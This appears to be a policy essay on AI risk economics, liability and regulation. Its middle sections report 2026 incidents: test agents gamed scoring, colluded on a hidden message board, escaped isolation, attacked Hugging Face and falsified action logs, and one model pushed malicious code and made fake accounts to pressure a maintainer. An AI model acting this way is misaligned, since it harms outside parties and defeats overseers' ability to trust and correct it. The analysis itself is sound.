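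Private firms would adopt the technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman would correct this with a tax on use that differs by sector. In their example with the slower technology, the tax formula gives zero in the safest sector and about 99 percent of output in the most dangerous one. A tax that high is close to a temporary ban on use. They show that if the government can't set a different tax for each sector, keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors for a time is better than doing nothing.

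These are rules on use, and the model has no equivalent of a capability ban. In it, the new technology improves at the same rate whether or not anyone uses it, and does no harm until a sector adopts it. The model therefore supports acting before harm occurs, but not limiting what developers may build. To support such limits, it would have to assume that the technology is dangerous as soon as it exists, for example because someone could steal it.

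### Learning only by using

Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn about the danger by waiting, at the same speed however many sectors have adopted the technology. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024, published in *Economic Policy* in 2025), Gans calls this "lab learning" and works out what happens if harms instead appear only when people use the technology.

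Gans has two periods. Using the technology brings a benefit of b per period, and if it is harmful, damage of d, which is larger than b. Suppose that people can abandon it after the first period. If the probability of harm is μ, and people value the second period at a fraction β of the first, the expected value of full adoption is

b − μd + β(1 − μ)b.

The first two terms are the expected result of the first period, and the last is the benefit of continuing if the technology turns out to be safe. Take a benefit of 1, damage of 3, a 40 percent probability of harm and β of 0.9. The first period has an expected loss of 0.2, but the second has an expected gain of 0.54. People should therefore adopt the technology in full, because otherwise they will never find out whether it is safe. If the probability of harm is too high, they should not adopt it at all, but partial adoption is never the best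 choice when adoption is reversible.

Partial adoption makes sense if people can't reverse their decision, because they have to weigh what they would learn against damage they couldn't undo. Even so, Gans finds that a planner who expects the technology to do more harm than good may want to try it on a limited scale.

Which assumption is better depends on the harm. Nobody could have discovered in a laboratory how teenagers would use social media, so waiting would have taught people little. But the Franklin Institute could test boilers to learn why they burst. Gans concentrates on harms such as misinformation, lost jobs and cyberattacks, and says that worries about catastrophe mostly concern more advanced AI. Learning by use has no value if a disaster leaves no second period in which to apply the lessons. Acemoglu and Lensman list early experiments in a few sectors as a question for later work,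 so the two sides are closer than their main conclusions suggest.

### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Charles Jones (2023) considers an irreversible harm, human extinction. In his first model, AI raises consumption by g percent a year, but each year of using it also carries a probability δ of killing everyone. He asks how long people should keep using it.

The answer depends on how much people value being alive compared with being richer. Jones uses v for the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Americans act as if a year of life is worth about $250,000, and average consumption is about $40,000, so v is about 6. Another year of AI brings extra consumption of g and an expected loss of δ × v. People should therefore continue until v has risen to

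v = g/δ.

If AI raises growth to 10 percent and the risk is 1 percent a year, g/δ is 10, which is more than 6, so people should use the AI, at least for a while. If the risk is 2 percent a year, g/δ is only 5, so they should stop at once. Jones says he made up both risk figures.

How long people should use the AI depends on how quickly life becomes more valuable as they get richer. Economists describe this with a number called γ, which measures how fast the enjoyment of extra consumption declines. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, without limit. People should then use the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one in three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, well-being can never exceed 7 in Jones's units. It is 6 today and would be 6.5 if consumption doubled. People should then stop after four and a half years, having accepted a 4 percent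 risk of extinction.

In a second model, people decide once whether to use AI, and all the extinction risk comes at the start. Jones calculates the largest risk worth taking.

| Value of γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the yearly death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In the middle column, if γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth is hardly worth more risk than fast growth, because people's utility is already close to its ceiling. But longer lives are in the same units as extinction, so a person might reasonably accept some chance of dying now for a good chance of living to 200. Caring more about future generations doesn't necessarily make people more cautious, since those generations would also live longer. In one of Jones's examples with very low discounting, the acceptable risk rises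 above 90 percent.

Jones offers the table as a way to see which assumptions matter, not as a set of safety limits. He points out that it treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Many people think extinction is much worse and would want lower limits.

### The price of waiting

Jones's table compares using AI now with never using it. It leaves out waiting until safety research has reduced the risk, which he says may be best, but his formulas can be used to estimate the effect of a delay. With γ of 2 and growth of 10 percent, postponing AI by a year lowers total well-being by about 0.2 percent, so the delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of extinction by about 0.2 percentage points. If AI would also halve the death rate, the delay has to cut the risk by about 0.6 points, because more people die while they wait. Even with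 γ of 1, where Jones's first model justifies using AI despite a one in three chance of extinction, the required cut is only about 0.7 points.

Delay does little harm in this model because it only postpones the benefits, while extinction would end them. An extension by Tom Houlden, *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, also looks at pauses. In August 2025 Houlden corrected an error in the code, and the new results show that some pause is best in cases where the original results did not.

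*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, a 2025 paper by Jones, concludes that spending at least 1 percent of national income a year on reducing that risk can be justified even if people care nothing about future generations. At the usual American value of about $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's average income.

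In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, sectors adopt the faster technology gradually, and by the time the last ones do, it could produce almost three times as much as the old one. If no disaster was ever coming, those last sectors will have given up a lot of output by waiting, with no benefit.

Delay can also be dangerous. Acemoglu and Lensman cite a 2020 model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which existential risk rises as people get richer, then falls once they devote enough research to safety. Slower growth could therefore keep people in the dangerous period for longer. If AI could reduce some other risk, such as a pandemic, delaying it could also leave people exposed to that risk for longer.

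All these estimates of the value of delay assume that one planner sets the pace for everyone. If one country waits and its rivals don't, it bears the full loss from waiting, and the risk may hardly fall.

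## How AI systems compare with earlier technologies

The fifth premise of the argument from fire is that AI resembles earlier technologies in the ways that matter. AI is like a car in some ways and unlike it in others, so a test of the premise has to start from what made it possible to govern earlier technologies by their results. Five conditions did much of the work:

- A person or company is responsible for each use. Police can usually find the driver of a car.
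- The harm is visible and bounded. Nobody overlooks a burst boiler, and it hurts only people nearby.
- People have time to adapt. Americans drove for decades before Congress set safety standards, and the country survived the wait.
- The maker can recall a faulty product.
- Harmful uses can be separated from good ones. A law can forbid drunk driving and leave other driving alone.

Earlier technologies did not all meet these conditions. Leaded petrol, for example, did not meet the first two, and governments eventually banned it. So when a condition isn't met, rules on use and penalties after harm are likely to work less well. That is a reason to consider rules that apply earlier, though not necessarily a ban.

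### Who answers for an agent's attack

An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps without a person approving each one. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit known software flaws, hundreds of them attacked another company. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. OpenAI gave METR's investigators more than a thousand records of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

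OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Mistakes in the test made some agents' tasks impossible, and many of those agents began looking for ways to cheat. On 8 July one agent set up a message board on a system they shared. About 1,200 agents used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files, many of them about how to fool the software that scored the test. By 11 July about 700 agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

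METR concluded that the attack's main aim was to find out how the scoring worked, not to steal answers. Agents joined in even though they acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. It was also pointless, because the agents had found a way to produce passing answers within hours. They expected a further check on how they had obtained those answers, but as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built one.

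A second incident came to light the same month at the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models. AISI had asked several models to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unauthorized action against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs that used Claude Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code (AISI, 2026). The attempt caused no real-world harm.

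Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the test in simulation to find out why. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people. It also frequently attacked in situations where it told the researchers, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

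No person chose either victim, so nobody corresponds to the drunk driver, but the organizations involved are still easy to name. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that calling the agents "rogue" draws attention away from managers' decisions, and that investigators who concentrate on the models' behaviour risk building OpenAI's defence for it. OpenAI's own account gives their argument some support. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had seen models escaping from their isolated test environment in late May and let the evaluation run. By early November 2026, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general had opened inquiries.

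Responsibility for the British incident is more divided. Anthropic made the model, but AISI deliberately left internet access on and ran Mythos 5 without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases. In four other incidents that Anthropic has described, an outside company had built the evaluations. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access. Courts already divide blame among several companies when a product fails, so this difficulty isn't new.

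The first condition therefore holds, but the responsible party is usually a company that did not intend the act. A drunk-driving law gives the driver a reason to stay sober. A fine cannot deter an AI agent, so the penalty has to make the company test and contain its agents more carefully, which is also the aim of design rules and licences. The condition holds less well for models that anyone can download, because whoever runs one is legally responsible but may be anonymous or in another country.

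### How visible and how limited the harm has been

Both incidents did little damage compared with a steamboat explosion. A week after the news broke, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI Hugging Face hack* that the agents had reached four accounts and that security researchers considered the attack noisy, old-fashioned and stoppable. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

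The harm was less visible while it was developing. OpenAI said in a presentation that agents had been using unauthorized message boards in training since May, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary by one of the investigators (Greenblatt, 2026). The agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own computers also continued after 13 July, the end of the period METR studied. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover how far the agents got into anyone's systems or how well the safeguards worked, so its report can't establish how bad the incident was.

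Investigators also depended on records that some agents had tried to falsify. These agents found a way to make it look as if they had run one command when they had run another, and such false entries appeared in about 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated. All of them were small, and Greenblatt describes them as easy-to-notice tests. He adds that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Air-crash investigators, by contrast, can trust a flight recorder partly because an aircraft does not falsify its own records. The transcripts were also so long that METR had to leave much of the reading to other AI agents, which it calls often unreliable.

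The incidents were valuable near misses. Nobody died, and OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all published accounts that others can learn from, much as American pilots report their mistakes to NASA. Relying on liability could discourage this openness. Pilots report because NASA can't punish them, whereas a company that invites outside investigators may be producing evidence for a lawsuit. METR's staff acknowledge that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, and that this influenced how they drafted and edited their report, though they stand by its conclusions.

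We can't infer much from either incident about how much harm an AI agent could cause. The agents at OpenAI were trying to get information about a test. If 700 of them had been trying to shut down a hospital network, the same access might have let them do far more damage. Their number also sets them apart from earlier technologies. Cars of the same model can share a defect, but agents can also communicate with one another and divide up work.

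### Months to adapt, and no recall

Companies keep their most capable models on their own computers and sell access to them. If one of these closed models turns out to be dangerous, its maker can change it or switch it off faster than any carmaker could recall a car. But anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, which are the billions of numbers it learned in training, and its maker can't take back those copies.

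The lag between closed and open-weight models is therefore a rough measure of how long people have to adapt before a new ability can no longer be withdrawn. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured it by taking an open-weight model's score on a combined index of AI tests and finding when a publicly available closed model first matched it. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights were released on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model.

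The lag is longer for hacking, the ability at issue in both incidents. *Open-weight models*, a page of measurements from the research group Epoch AI, put it at six to seven months in October 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the gap was four to seven months for two slightly older models and narrower than it had been through most of 2025.

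| Source | What it compares | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, best open-weight model | 93 days |
| Raschka | General ability, best American open-weight model (Amazon Ergo) | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average for early 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| AISI | Hacking, recent models | 4–7 months |
| AISI | Hacking, most of 2025 | 6–10 months |

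These figures understate the time defenders have in one respect, because they count from the day a closed model goes on sale. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A developer that finds a dangerous ability before release can wait longer to release the model, which gives defenders more time. Even so, the time is very short by historical standards. The shortest delay in the earlier table of safety rules was the 31 years between the Grand Canyon air collision and compulsory warning devices, about 120 times as long as Kimi's lag.

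A developer's safeguards offer little protection once an ability is in an open-weight model. The safety group SaferAI gave GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese open-weight model, tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology, and it refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Training the next version to refuse would not affect copies already downloaded. The need for a specialized data centre won't limit access for long either. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer hardware matched the best models from a year or less earlier.

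Some earlier technologies could not be recalled either. Nobody could retrieve the CFCs already in the air when governments banned them, and American officials could not retrieve strong encryption software in the 1990s. But CFCs slowly break down, and the encryption was mostly useful to the people who had it. For a downloadable model that can attack computers, the third and fourth conditions both fail within months of each other.

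### One discovery with two uses

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers found them separately while testing unreleased models. This cryptography relies on mathematical problems that are supposed to be too hard to solve in any reasonable time, and a weakness is a way to solve them faster than anyone thought possible. The companies said the weaknesses had always existed and were not an immediate threat to the public.

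An attacker and a defender would want the same discovery, which makes it both a lion and a lamb in von Neumann's terms. An attacker might use it to read other people's secrets, while a defender would take it as a warning to replace the system before that happens. No rule about permitted uses could have let the companies make the defensive discovery without also making the offensive one.

The companies were able to separate the warning from the method. They told the US government first, then told the public that a problem existed, and kept the details secret. The warning is enough for most defenders. A bank, for example, can switch to newer "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses, without knowing how the attack works. The warning also helps attackers somewhat, because they now know there is something to find. Secrecy also leaves outsiders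 guessing, and *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets.

The benefit of a discovery also depends on its timing. In late July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that a Claude model had found an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a new digital signature scheme. No production system was affected, so the finding did almost nothing for attackers and may have spared people from adopting a flawed scheme. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there was no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world is now choosing new ones and those that survive AI's attacks will deserve more trust. He made an exception for the possibility that AI undermines all the hard problems cryptographers rely on.

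A security fix can help attackers because it reveals where the flaw was. In an experiment that Epoch AI published in October 2026, researchers gave an open-weight model, GLM 5.3, fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. The model turned the fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. The sensible response is to ship fixes faster, since nobody would be safer if programmers stopped writing them.

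The fifth condition fails for knowledge of this kind, but it holds for many other uses of AI. For example, a law can forbid cloning someone's voice to defraud their parents without restricting any legitimate use. For discoveries about security, governments and companies can control who learns of them first and how quickly everyone else repairs the damage, but they still face the shortage of time.

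### The case for AI as normal technology

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, the computer scientists who criticized the nuclear analogy, have made the most developed case that premise 5 is true. They first set it out in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI belongs with electricity and the internet, which transformed societies but remained tools under human control. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) later explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that the word does not mean mundane or predictable. When Narayanan appeared on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), Klein described the pair's view in terms very close to the argument from fire, saying they argue that people already know roughly how to handle AI because it resembles earlier technologies that transformed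 society.

Narayanan and Kapoor first claim that AI will spread slowly. They distinguish between inventing new methods, developing products, and changing how people and organizations work, each of which has its own speed limit. Factory owners, for example, took decades to benefit much from electricity because they had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers around it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey from August 2024 in which 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but so infrequently that it accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours. They expect the largest economic effects to take decades, which would leave time for the kind of trial and error that made cars safer.

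They also expect people to stay in control of AI systems and to spend a growing share of their work directing and checking them. They think the usual concept of superintelligence is incoherent, and see no need for drastic policies based on the difficulty of controlling it.

They therefore argue that governments should build resilience instead of pursuing nonproliferation, which means trying to keep dangerous abilities in few hands. A model asked for a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is for marketing or fraud, so they would put the defences where the context is clearer, such as in email filters. They argue that nonproliferation is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan adds that it makes shocks more sudden when they come, because a society that has never faced a danger has had no practice in dealing with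 it. He also thinks that many proposed defences against superintelligence would concentrate power in companies and governments.

### The exchange with Derek Thompson

The journalist Derek Thompson questioned this view in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026), where he gave a mixed answer to whether AI is normal. In a reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan explain that he agreed with them about the economy. Growth was average, American unemployment was below 5 percent, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that seemed easy to automate. So far, the labour market looked as it would with any other general-purpose technology.

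Thompson was much more worried about hacking and biological weapons. AI models develop abilities that their developers did not plan or predict, and he thought this made AI unlike even the most powerful earlier technologies. If nobody knows what a model can do until it exists, rules based on past harms may always be out of date. He concluded that AI is abnormal, which by his reasoning justifies extraordinary rules that stop companies from selling products judged too dangerous.

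Kapoor and Narayanan replied that he had not said exactly which measures he wanted, so they proposed a definition. An intervention is more extraordinary the more it has these features:

- It restricts people because of harm that someone expects, not harm that has happened.
- It burdens people who are not directly responsible, such as the maker of a tool that a criminal might misuse.
- It bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency order.

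They don't rule out such measures, but they want stronger justification for each added feature, especially if a less restrictive alternative exists. Few people regret the boiler inspections of 1852 or airliner certification, though by the first test the inspections were somewhat extraordinary and certification was more so.

Kapoor and Narayanan's main example of the alternative is computer security. Programs that search other software for flaws have outperformed human experts for years, and anyone can download them. Attackers could use these programs, but defenders used them too and had better access to their own systems, and software became safer. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that in the internet's rough early years, fifteen-year-olds could take down major shopping sites. They now want funding for AI-assisted security testing at schools, hospitals and power grids, which can't afford it themselves.

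They make a similar argument about biology. An AI model can supply instructions, but someone who wants to make a weapon still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Governments can act on each of these, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA, which works whether or not the buyer had help from AI.

### How the case stands after the events of 2026

Slow diffusion is the best-supported part of the case when it comes to jobs. It is much less reassuring about attacks, as Kapoor and Narayanan recognize, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organization to adopt anything. They give less weight to the fact that defences also have to diffuse. Someone has to install the fix at each hospital, and the habits and budgets that slow the adoption of AI at work slow that down as well. If attackers can use new capabilities as soon as they are invented, while defenders have to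 wait for organizations to adopt them, slow diffusion adds to the danger.

The cryptographic findings allow a rough comparison between how fast defenders can adapt and how fast hacking capabilities spread. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know more about the weaknesses than almost anyone, had planned to spend several years moving their own systems to the new standards. They now intend to finish in the first half of 2027, up to seven months after the announcement, and to move critical systems sooner. Open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking by about the same amount of time. Other organizations may have longer to prepare than this suggests, because the models that found the weaknesses are not on sale. But two companies made such discoveries separately, so a third could too, and a small hospital will probably need more time than Anthropic to move its systems.

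There is also good evidence that defenders benefit. As far as anyone has disclosed, researchers found the weaknesses first and reported them to the government. In August 2026 more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed an open letter about AI and hacking. They wrote that AI was already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses that had built up for years, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that they also warned that organizations had only months to prepare. Many of the signatories sell AI or security products, so both statements call for some caution.

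The break-ins support the normal-technology view insofar as ordinary defences could have stopped them, which is a reason to improve those defences. But they also strain that view, because agents chose victims on their own in tests at two separate organizations. The flaw-finding programs that Kapoor and Narayanan use as their precedent never did this. In a September essay on these events, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) look for a middle ground between security specialists and AI safety researchers, many of whom saw a crisis of alignment (making AI systems reliably act as intended).

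The measurements mostly support Kapoor and Narayanan on nonproliferation. If open-weight models catch up within three to seven months, withholding a model can't keep its abilities rare for long. But a few months matter a lot to someone replacing a cryptographic system. Kapoor and Narayanan partly accept this, saying that testing models before release could, if done well, give defenders more time. Their remaining disagreement with people like Thompson is over whether governments should try to extend the delay from months to years, which would mean restricting open-weight models.

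Resilience also has a practical weakness, because it requires many agencies, companies and local institutions to act together. Kapoor and Narayanan call the American government's record on this underwhelming, and they think this failing makes extraordinary measures, which a president can order alone, more appealing. Their biological proposals look more promising than their proposals on hacking, because someone making a biological weapon has to obtain physical things that a government can monitor, while a hacker may need only software.

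### Today's models and superintelligence

Narayanan (2026), who helped develop the normal-technology view, argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* that it is correct unless a discontinuity occurs, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems that then do the same. He thinks people should take that possibility seriously, though he doubts that any single laboratory achievement would put everyone out of work.

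Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so the last column of this table is based on reasoning about a hypothetical system, while the middle column is based on events and measurements.

| Condition | Today's models | A superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Someone is responsible | Mostly met, though the company may not have intended the act | A company could be liable in law but unable to pay |
| Harm is visible and bounded | Met so far, with some attempts to falsify records | Doubtful if the system is better at hiding than people are at looking |
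| Time to adapt | Probably years for jobs, but months for hacking | Unknown, and shortest if AI speeds up its own development |
| Recall | Met for closed models, not for open-weight ones | Possible only while people can still switch it off |
| Separable uses | Met for many uses, not for security research | Unlikely, since the ability is general |

Premise 5 is a reasonable assumption for most tasks people use current models for, such as writing, programming and customer service. It is a poor one for hacking, where three of the five conditions are already weak or missing. Since the same model can be used for both kinds of task, judging a particular ability and how its maker releases it is more useful than judging "AI" as a whole.

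The dispute over superintelligence is largely about whether greater intelligence would bring greater power. Narayanan and Kapoor think that people decide how much access and authority an AI system gets, and can keep limiting both however intelligent it becomes. If they are right, the conditions could hold well beyond today's models. The July incidents cast some doubt on this view. OpenAI had decided that its agents should have no contact with one another, but they found a way to communicate through a tool for installing software.

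## What rules on AI uses and AI capabilities have done so far

Governments have begun to regulate both what people do with AI and what AI systems can do. The United States has controlled exports of advanced chips since 2022, but nearly everything else in the record is less than two years old, and some of the most important rules have yet to take effect.

### The investors' case for regulating use

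The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigns for regulating the use of AI but not its development. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, its head of AI policy, Perault (2025), argues that governments have usually treated technology this way. If someone attacks a person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker and doesn't dictate how to make hammers. American lawmakers didn't regulate the internet's basic protocols in the 1990s, but people who broke the law online were still held responsible. Perault wants governments to enforce existing laws on fraud, civil rights and unfair trade, and to train prosecutors to handle cases that involve AI.

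The firm has a financial interest in this policy because it profits when the companies it backs grow. Those companies have included OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence, a start-up whose stated purpose is to build superintelligence. In 2025 the firm also helped launch Leading the Future, a campaign group with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI.

Perault is right that rules on development do little against fraud and burden start-ups most, and a16z argues the same in its guide to liability. His history is weaker, because American law has long governed how manufacturers build boilers, cars and airliners. Even computers are not quite an exception, because since about 1980 American rules have limited how much radio interference they may emit. A hammer is also a convenient example because it can't hurt anyone until a person picks it up, whereas OpenAI's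 agents targeted Hugging Face without any person choosing it.

### Europe's banned and high-risk uses

The European Union's AI Act is the most ambitious attempt to regulate AI by its uses. Since February 2025 it has banned a short list of them, including:

- Scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment.
- Predicting that someone will commit a crime from their personality or profile alone.
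- Building face-recognition databases by collecting pictures indiscriminately from the internet.
- Reading the emotions of workers or pupils, except for medical or safety reasons.

The last item shows how narrowly a rule on use can target a harm. An employer may not use the software to detect who is bored in a meeting, but the same software is legal in many other settings. A company that breaks one of these bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide sales, whichever is higher.

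A second, much longer list covers "high-risk" uses such as hiring, credit scoring, marking exams and policing. These remain legal, but companies must assess the risks, keep records and make sure a person can oversee the system. The duties were due to start in August 2026, but in May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for most of these uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products such as toys and lifts. They also agreed to ban AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent.

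Most of the European rules on AI uses therefore have no track record yet. They were delayed partly because the technical standards companies needed were not ready. Regulating by use requires a lot of work on standards, because a single general-purpose model can mark exams, screen job applicants and help run a power station, and each use needs its own definition of safe.

### Lawsuits after harm

Courts have moved faster, partly because they didn't need a new law. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which lets people talk to chatbots that play characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. Other families also sued. In November 2025, 13 months after the first lawsuit, the company stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. That was a large change to the product, and it came very quickly by the standards of boilers or leaded petrol. In January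 2026 the company agreed to settle Garcia's case and several others. The lawsuits may not be the only cause of the change, since federal regulators had opened an inquiry and senators had proposed a law against such chatbots for children.

California's case against OpenAI will test liability on a problem closer to loss of control. The state sued on 16 November 2026, about four months after the attack on Hugging Face. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by building AI without adequate safeguards, and that the attack was a foreseeable result. Most of Shavell's conditions for effective liability hold, because the company is easy to identify, it can afford to pay, and detailed records of the agents' behaviour exist.

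Even so, two difficulties are already visible. First, the known damage was small, so compensation equal to it would hardly affect OpenAI. To change the company's behaviour, the state would need larger penalties or an order to change its practices, which is why Weil wants courts to base penalties for near misses on the disasters that could have resulted. Second, a court would have to decide what safeguards a careful developer would have used. If it then ordered OpenAI to adopt them, the judge would be making a rule about development, even though the lawsuit was about an outcome.

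The case is less than three weeks old and has produced no ruling. OpenAI changed its procedures months before it was filed, so the suit can't have caused those changes, though fear of being sued might have.

### When to restrict a capability

*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, examines when punishing misuse is not enough. It describes misuse as a chain in which someone acquires the means, misuses them and causes harm, and other people then respond. Governments can intervene at any link, and the AI model is only one of the means. A person who uses AI to design a poison still needs chemicals to make it, and export controls connected to the Chemical Weapons Convention mostly restrict the chemicals rather than the knowledge.

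Restricting the AI model can reduce legitimate use more than misuse. When Anderljung and Hazell wrote their paper, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 refused to draw Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat. The filter might have stopped a propagandist, but it certainly stopped cartoonists. They therefore think a restriction is justified only if three things are true:

- Other measures are insufficient.
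- The potential harm is high.
- There is a targeted way to restrict the capability.

These conditions correspond to the earlier formula for comparing bans with rules on use. The first means that rules on use remove only a small share, r, of the harm. The second means that the total harm, H, is large. A targeted restriction removes much more of the harm, h, than of the benefit, b.

The answer depends on the capability. Email filters already catch much fraud, so the case for making models worse at writing persuasive emails is weak. The case for restricting help with engineering germs is much stronger, because an engineered germ could do enormous harm. Whether the third condition holds depends on how people get the model. A company that runs a model on its own computers can refuse dangerous requests, but users of early versions of Stable Diffusion, a downloadable image generator, could switch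 off its safety filter by deleting a few lines of code.

Anderljung and Hazell define misuse as intentional and leave out accidents, so their framework does not cover what happened in 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked another company without anyone intending it. When an agent chooses its own target, there is no misuser to identify or deter. The remaining options are to contain the agent or limit what it can do, which makes Anderljung and Hazell's first condition easier to meet.

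### Compute as a stand-in for capability

Lawmakers who want to act before a model causes harm need something they can measure early. Most have chosen training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. A common estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each word fragment it processes and D is the number of fragments in its training data. A developer can calculate this before training starts, whereas it can't know exactly what the finished model will be able to do.

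In the EU, any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose a "systemic risk" unless its maker can show otherwise. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA) and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10²⁶. A 2025 federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, uses the same threshold, according to Congress Docket, a website that summarizes bills. The bill would make federal testing a condition of deployment, with fines of at least $1 million a day, but senators have not debated it on the floor, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*.

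| Rule | Threshold (operations) | What a developer must do above it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents, protect the weights | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| California TFAIA | 10²⁶ | Report serious incidents and, for large companies, publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
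| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Similar duties | Due to start in January 2027 |
| Federal Risk Evaluation Act | 10²⁶ | Submit the model for testing before deployment | Proposed |

None of these rules forbids training a large model. They use compute to select models for scrutiny, so a mistake means either some unnecessary paperwork for a harmless model or failing to test a model that needed it.

Such mistakes are not rare. The European threshold would cover Meta's Llama 3.1 but not DeepSeek's V3, which did better on most standard tests and was trained with less than a tenth of the compute. Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens (fragments of text), which took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. V3, released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴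 operations.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave stronger evidence in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026. He wrote that better algorithms have contributed more than extra compute to recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations each to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. If California counts operations the same way, those models fall below its threshold, and a rival that trained only such models could reach the frontier without becoming a "frontier developer" under the law. Kaplan also said that public estimates of Claude's training compute have usually been too high, so outsiders can't rely on them to enforce a threshold.

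A fixed threshold also weakens with time. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, developers could match a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today with about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two. Efficiency gains would offset the tenfold difference between the Californian and European thresholds in about 15 months.

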